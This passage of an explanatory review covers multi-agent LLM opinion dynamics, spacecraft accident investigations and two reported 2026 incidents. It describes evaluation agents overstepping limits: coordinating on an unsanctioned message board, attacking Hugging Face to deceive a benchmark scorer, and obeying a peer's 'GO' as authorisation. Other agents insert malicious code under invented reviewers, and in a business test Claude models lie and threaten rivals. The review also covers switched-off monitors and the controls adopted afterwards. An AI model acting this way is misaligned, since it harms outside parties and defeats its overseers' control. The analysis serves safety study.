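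| Attackers among the 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of the honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three forecasts were within 0.8 points. A constant guess of 65% would also have been within the researchers' 5-point standard, but its average error would have been about five times as large.

Measuring the same response with invented histories worked less well. It overestimated a peaceful group's dismissal rate by 18 points, perhaps because real histories contain patterns that the invented ones lacked. But these single-agent measurements closely predicted the group's response when the alert came with an explicit rule against dismissal and the attackers gave no arguments. Agents tested alone followed that rule almost perfectly.

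After the attackers left or honest agents replaced them, the average dismissal rate returned to near its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. De Marzo and colleagues found a permanent change, but the two results are compatible because their theory predicts recovery when agents respond only weakly to the majority, and Llama 3.1 8B had one of the weaker responses among their nine models. By contrast, *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the measured behaviour of its agents to derive a self-sustaining consensus. Recovery therefore has to be established for each model and task.

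### Opinions on a scale and newer models

Agents with more than two options can move part of the way towards one another. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, asked agents for opinions from 0 to 100 and measured how far they moved when one neighbour's number changed. For every 10 points the neighbour moved, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 moved 1.5.

These figures ranked the groups in the wrong order. When six agents debated in ordinary language, the Claude agents ended up about 3 points apart, while the DeepSeek agents stayed far apart. How far an agent moved when it read written arguments from a whole group was a better predictor, and its correlation with the final spread of opinion was −0.70 across 16 models. Predicting the group therefore requires measuring how agents respond to the form of interaction they will have.

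Yang also found cases in which the individual answer does predict the group. Qwen 3.7 Max groups asked what percentage of the Earth is covered by water ended near 71, whether they started at 15 or at 90. Because the model also answers 71 when alone, this agreement is not evidence that group members influenced one another. DeepSeek groups instead ended near the average of their starting numbers.

The tanh rule also describes some small debates. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) estimated the conformity and bias of three models from groups whose agents all used the same model. These estimates closely predicted the results of groups that mixed the models. The mixed groups reached a weaker biased consensus because the models differed in how they responded to a majority.

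But no single rule fits every model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compared several rules on newer models. The best fit for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 was a rule in which each agent averages the opinions around it but stays partly anchored to its starting opinion. The best fit for Gemini 3.7 Flash was drift towards a common opinion, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it was movement towards the extremes. A developer would therefore need to know which rule fits a model before using its measured responses to predict a group.

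### Who meets whom

In most of these simulations, every agent could see or meet every other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) instead studied 16 agents playing the naming game in fixed networks, with three neighbours each. A longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones faster, so its effect could not have been predicted without knowing the network. The centralised networks also kept more competing names, so a network could settle faster without its agents agreeing on one name.

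Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents using the response tables that Flint and colleagues had measured. For 42 combinations of model and word pair, the agents always reached agreement, and in 40 of these the same word usually won in every type of network.

The network had a much larger effect on how easily committed agents could overturn a convention. In the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Someone who knew the agents' responses but not the network could usually have predicted which word would win, but their estimate of how many committed agents it would take to replace that word could have been off by a factor of more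 than ten.

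## Incidents and accident investigations in working systems

Accident investigators start from a system that has already failed, whereas experimenters choose which parts to combine and what counts as failure. Investigators sometimes find that every component worked as specified.

### Two spacecraft that followed their specifications

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. The lander's software was designed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Tests after the loss showed that the legs could produce the same signal when they unfolded, while the lander was still in the air. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team considers it most probable that this false signal caused the software to shut down the engines too early.

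Nobody can confirm what caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, presents several possible causes. The lander sent no data during its descent that could decide between them, as Young acknowledged in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*.

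The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two identical guidance units. Both ran a routine from the older Ariane 4 that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On the new rocket's flight path, a number in this routine grew too large for the software to convert. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, so both shut down at almost the same time, and the rocket lost its guidance.

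The rule that a unit should shut down after an error made sense for random hardware faults, because a backup could take over. If each unit breaks in one flight out of 100, independently of the other, both break in one flight out of 10,000. But an error caused by the flight path affects both units on every flight that follows that path. A second copy of a language model is a poor backup for the same reason, since an input that causes an error in one copy tends to cause it in the other.

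The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, which the supplier followed. Nobody tested a unit on that path, although the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that such a test would have exposed the fault. Engineers simulated many complete flights, but with software in place of the guidance units. The board thought it risky to assume from the unit's success in separate tests, or from its flights on the older rocket, that it would work on Ariane 5.

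Accounts of the Ariane 5 Flight 501 loss disagree about whether to blame the guidance unit. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that the real causes were faults in the engineering of the whole system. The unit met its specification, but the specification was wrong for this rocket. In contract terms, the unit's guarantee depended on an unwritten assumption about the flight path. The board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to be required to declare such limits.

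### Safety as control over interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident without a component failure. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how one would affect the other. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe if its designers, operators and software keep its behaviour within certain limits, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander touches down". An accident happens when they fail to enforce a limit, whether or not a component has failed.

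Leveson's method for finding such problems, called STPA, starts with the losses to prevent and the commands that control the system. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous:

- if nobody gives it when the system needs it
- if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long

For the lander, one dangerous case is an order to stop the engines in mid-air. The analysts then look for anything that could lead the software to give that order, including a false signal from legs that are working properly. Analysts who considered only how each component might break could miss that signal. But the method depends on people thinking of the right dangers, and it doesn't estimate how likely an accident is.

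A system can be unsafe even when its components are sound. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in AI, the reverse might also be true, with unreliable components forming a safe system. The paper borrows a distinction from the study of human error. The "person approach" is to blame an individual and respond with training or discipline. The "system approach" is to accept that people will make mistakes and change their surroundings so that mistakes are rarer or do less harm. Training a model to behave better resembles the person approach, and Bellay and colleagues want developers to add the system approach. They suggest limiting what an agent can send to its tools, having a separate agent look for harmless-looking steps that add up to an attack, and making the agent work out the consequences of a plan before acting.

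If an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task out of 100 and a check blocks 95% of those attempts, a forbidden action succeeds in one task out of 2,000, even though the agent itself is no better. Bellay and colleagues report no experiment, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't look for a way around the check, which AI agents, unlike rocket parts, sometimes do.

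### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain hidden text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

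These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

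OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) connects the attack to tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the benchmark's scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they were looking in Hugging Face's data mainly for a way to deceive the scorer, rather than for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

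The agents divided the work among themselves. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time.

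### How the agents influenced one another

On 11 July, the day the attack grew, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that the method worked. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table shows the main ones.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
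|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or shared resources | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most agents had a reason connected with their own task, and a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. But these reasons don't separate individual motives from the group's influence. Agents had used the board to spread the mistaken belief about the scorer, so an agent that joined "to learn about the scorer" may have been acting on an idea it got from others. The classification is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, produced it, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it closely.

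Individual records provide clearer evidence that agents influenced one another. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to harm outside systems. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the peer had no authority to give it.

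Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents refused to join the attack. However, Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

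The board's effect on the agents' behaviour is hard to determine because the agents on it were not typical. They were at most about 6% of those launched, and most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare these agents with others that had the same impossible tasks but never found it. The jump to 90% may have happened because agents joined when they saw others doing so, or because the board gave them a working method that they would also have used if they had found it alone.

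### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer refusals and without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It also did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often the same models would do this in ordinary products.

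The company also missed warnings, and, as in the hidden-profile experiments, nobody put the separate facts together. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using the board, and that staff decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May sighting was. They cleared the board without recognising what it was, and agents soon built another.

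Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness, so the agents had not simply misunderstood an open-ended request. But outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompt.

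### Mythos 5 and the open internet

A second incident came to light on 28 July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

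In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

One agent controlled all the invented reviewers, although they looked like a group. The evidence of cooperation between agents is more limited. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so the 21% can't be treated as a rate from separate trials. One agent's behaviour may have made similar behaviour more likely in later runs.

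AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The programmer Willison (2026) finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

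### Failed composition or incomplete tests

Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to groups. Anderson thinks that a message board worsened the existing faults of the agents using it and gave them abilities they might have lacked alone. Anderson also cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers divided harmful work into tasks that looked harmless separately. This case fits the conclusion best, because an accurate check of each task could still miss the purpose of the whole. But people made the plan, so the case is not evidence that agents cause one another to misbehave.

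The alternative explanation is that nobody had tested the individual agents well enough. OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A tester could look for all four in a single agent by giving it an impossible task, a shared system it could misuse, and planted messages that appear to come from other agents. OpenAI's training records contained warning signs before the attack, but nobody had searched for them. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

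Anderson grants that the agents had probably begun to misbehave before they found the board, and that tests of one agent could in theory bring out the same behaviour, but rightly objects that such tests would not reveal what a large group might become capable of. On 9 July, no agent could have been tempted by the method that hundreds used two days later, because none had discovered it. A tester would have needed to know in advance what hundreds of agents would discover together to write realistic planted messages.

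Researchers could now separate the two explanations by replaying the record to fresh copies of the model. All the copies would get the same impossible tasks, but some would see the full board, some would see the working method without any sign that peers were using it, and some would see neither. If signs of peers made no difference to how often the copies attacked, the group would have mattered mainly as a source of methods. If the copies attacked much more often when they saw others doing so, the group would also have been a source of pressure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not run this experiment because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

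For now, the evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Better tests of single agents could probably have revealed the agents' willingness to cheat and to obey strangers. They could not have measured the group's ability to attack, which depended on discoveries that the agents shared. Some of Anderson's other conclusions have less support, such as the claim that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than their individual members. These agents kept to the modest goal of passing a test, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

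These incidents have no control group, so they can't show how often agents combine in harmful ways without being told to. They also don't show that groups are more dangerous than single agents, since AISI's most serious case involved one agent acting alone.

### Tests and rules for several agents

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. When Anderson reviewed these cards in August 2026, tests of several agents together were rare. The only examples were Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

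In that one test, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Training that protects an agent from others can therefore make it treat them worse, and a developer might not notice without testing it against competitors.

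OpenAI and AISI responded to their incidents mostly by strengthening the controls around agents, as Leveson's approach would recommend. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, and to stop when a task is impossible. AISI is adding monitoring during its tests, narrowing internet access, and checking that challenges can be solved as intended.

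An Australian framework from August 2026 addresses organisations that use agents rather than develop models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote it at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, which has not committed itself to following it. They distinguish three settings by how much authority covers all the agents:

| Setting | Who sets the rules | Example |
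|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | A company's internal system for processing claims |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules | A marketplace where different companies' agents trade |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet |

Reid and colleagues ask an organisation to identify which setting its system belongs to and which controls suit the risks there. The organisation should then decide whether to use the system, keep supervising it if it is used, and recognise which failures the organisation could not stop by itself. Recognising those failures matters more in each successive setting, because other people operate more of the controls.

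Both incidents illustrate this. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to be a case of singular governance, but once the agents reached the internet, Hugging Face locked them out of its systems. AISI had opened its test to the internet from the start, and a volunteer outside the institute rejected the malicious code. An organisation that treats its system as a case of singular governance is therefore also assuming that its agents can't leave that setting. Deciding whether that assumption is safe requires testing the agents together, and Reid and colleagues list methods for such tests as still missing.
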